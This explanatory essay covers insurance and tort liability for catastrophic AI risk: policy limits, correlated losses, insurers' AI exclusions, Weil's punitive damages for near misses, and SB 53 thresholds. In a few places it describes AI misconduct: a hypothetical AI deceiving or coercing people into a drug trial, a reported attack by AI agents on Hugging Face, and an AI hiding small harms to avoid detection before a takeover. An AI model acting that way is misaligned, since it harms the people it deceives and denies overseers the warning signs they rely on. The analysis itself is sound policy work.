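An insurer bases its premiums on the average amount it expects to pay in claims, and keeps money in reserve for bad years. It can do this for AI only if each policy has a limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and there is a 1% chance each year of a loss at least that large. Those losses cost the insurer $1 million a year on average, whether the actual damage is $100 million or $100 trillion. Without a limit, the insurer would face the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem, where rare disasters can make the expected loss infinite, so no premium would be high enough.

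A limit on each policy doesn't protect an insurer much if thousands of customers make claims at once. An insurer might cover 10,000 firms, each with a $1 million policy and a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 140. If the firms all use the same AI model and their losses would all come from a single flaw in it, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw appears.

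Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, which supplies policy wording to much of the American industry.

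Insurers may still sell separate AI policies, but the cover is small compared with the feared losses. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage threshold in California's definition.

Courts face a similar limit, because a company can't pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Halving the danger would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but save shareholders only $500 million, so managers who thought only about money would refuse to spend $1 billion on it. If humanity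 went extinct, no court could award damages and nobody could receive them.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it capped reactor owners' liability through the Price-Anderson Act. Owners now buy $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. The cap made nuclear plants insurable by shifting the worst losses to victims and taxpayers.

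### Gabriel Weil's damages for near misses

In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make companies pay in advance for possible catastrophes that no court could punish afterwards. He argues that when an AI causes limited harm in a way that could have been disastrous, courts should add punitive damages to ordinary compensation, even if nobody at the company acted maliciously or recklessly.

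In one of his examples, an AI running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them are hurt. Compensation would cover their injuries, but the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a more powerful system with the same flaw might do far worse.

Suppose a certain kind of failure usually causes $10 million of harm, but for every thousand such cases, one causes $1 trillion, which the company could never pay. Spreading that $1 trillion over the thousand smaller cases adds $1 billion of punitive damages to each. The company then has a reason to prevent all failures of this kind, including the one that would ruin it. Amodei reasons similarly about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a more capable system that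 behaved the same way could do far greater damage.

American law would make Weil's method difficult to apply. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example, that would limit punitive damages to less than $100 million, under a tenth of the amount Weil's method produces. Legislators could change some of these rules, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

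A court would also have to estimate how often such a failure leads to disaster. If the rate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the extra damages would fall from $1 billion to $1 million. Researchers who disagree widely about the chance of extinction would probably disagree about this rate too, and each side could hire witnesses who favor its estimate. The calculation also requires a finite estimate of the worst case. If a court treated extinction as an infinite loss, a minor accident could bankrupt even a careful developer.

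The most serious objection is that some catastrophes may have no near misses. An AI capable of taking control from people might avoid small harms that would give it away, so the first incident could be the catastrophe itself. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models, which would make developers pay before any accident and give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies, and any cover they did sell would have a limit. His proposal would work best against failures that often cause small harms and only rarely cause large ones.

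### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold of a billion dollars treats a billion-dollar loss and human extinction alike. If one model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone, both pose a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, and their developers have the same duties and face the same maximum fine. A third model that was certain to cause $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would not pose a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it.

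The requirement of a single incident also excludes harms that build up over many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk. Neither would the gradual damage to trust and institutions that Kasirzadeh fears. Other laws can cover these harms, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show, but a company that looked only for catastrophic risks under this definition would miss them.

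More risk levels would help distinguish outcomes by size. OpenAI separates "High" from "Critical", and under the EU's Code, greater risk calls for more scrutiny. But the top level of any such scale has no upper limit, so it still groups together outcomes of very different sizes.

Finite thresholds make agreement easier because people can decide when a company must act without settling how bad the worst case is. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy 10⁵² future lives and someone who counts only the people alive today can both accept that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs safeguards before release.

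Governments would need at least a rough idea of how bad the worst case could be to decide how much to spend on prevention. A 50-person threshold doesn't help them choose between $3 million and $300 billion a year. Jones's estimate that spending 1% of GDP would often be worthwhile is more useful here because it accounts for the size of the worst case.
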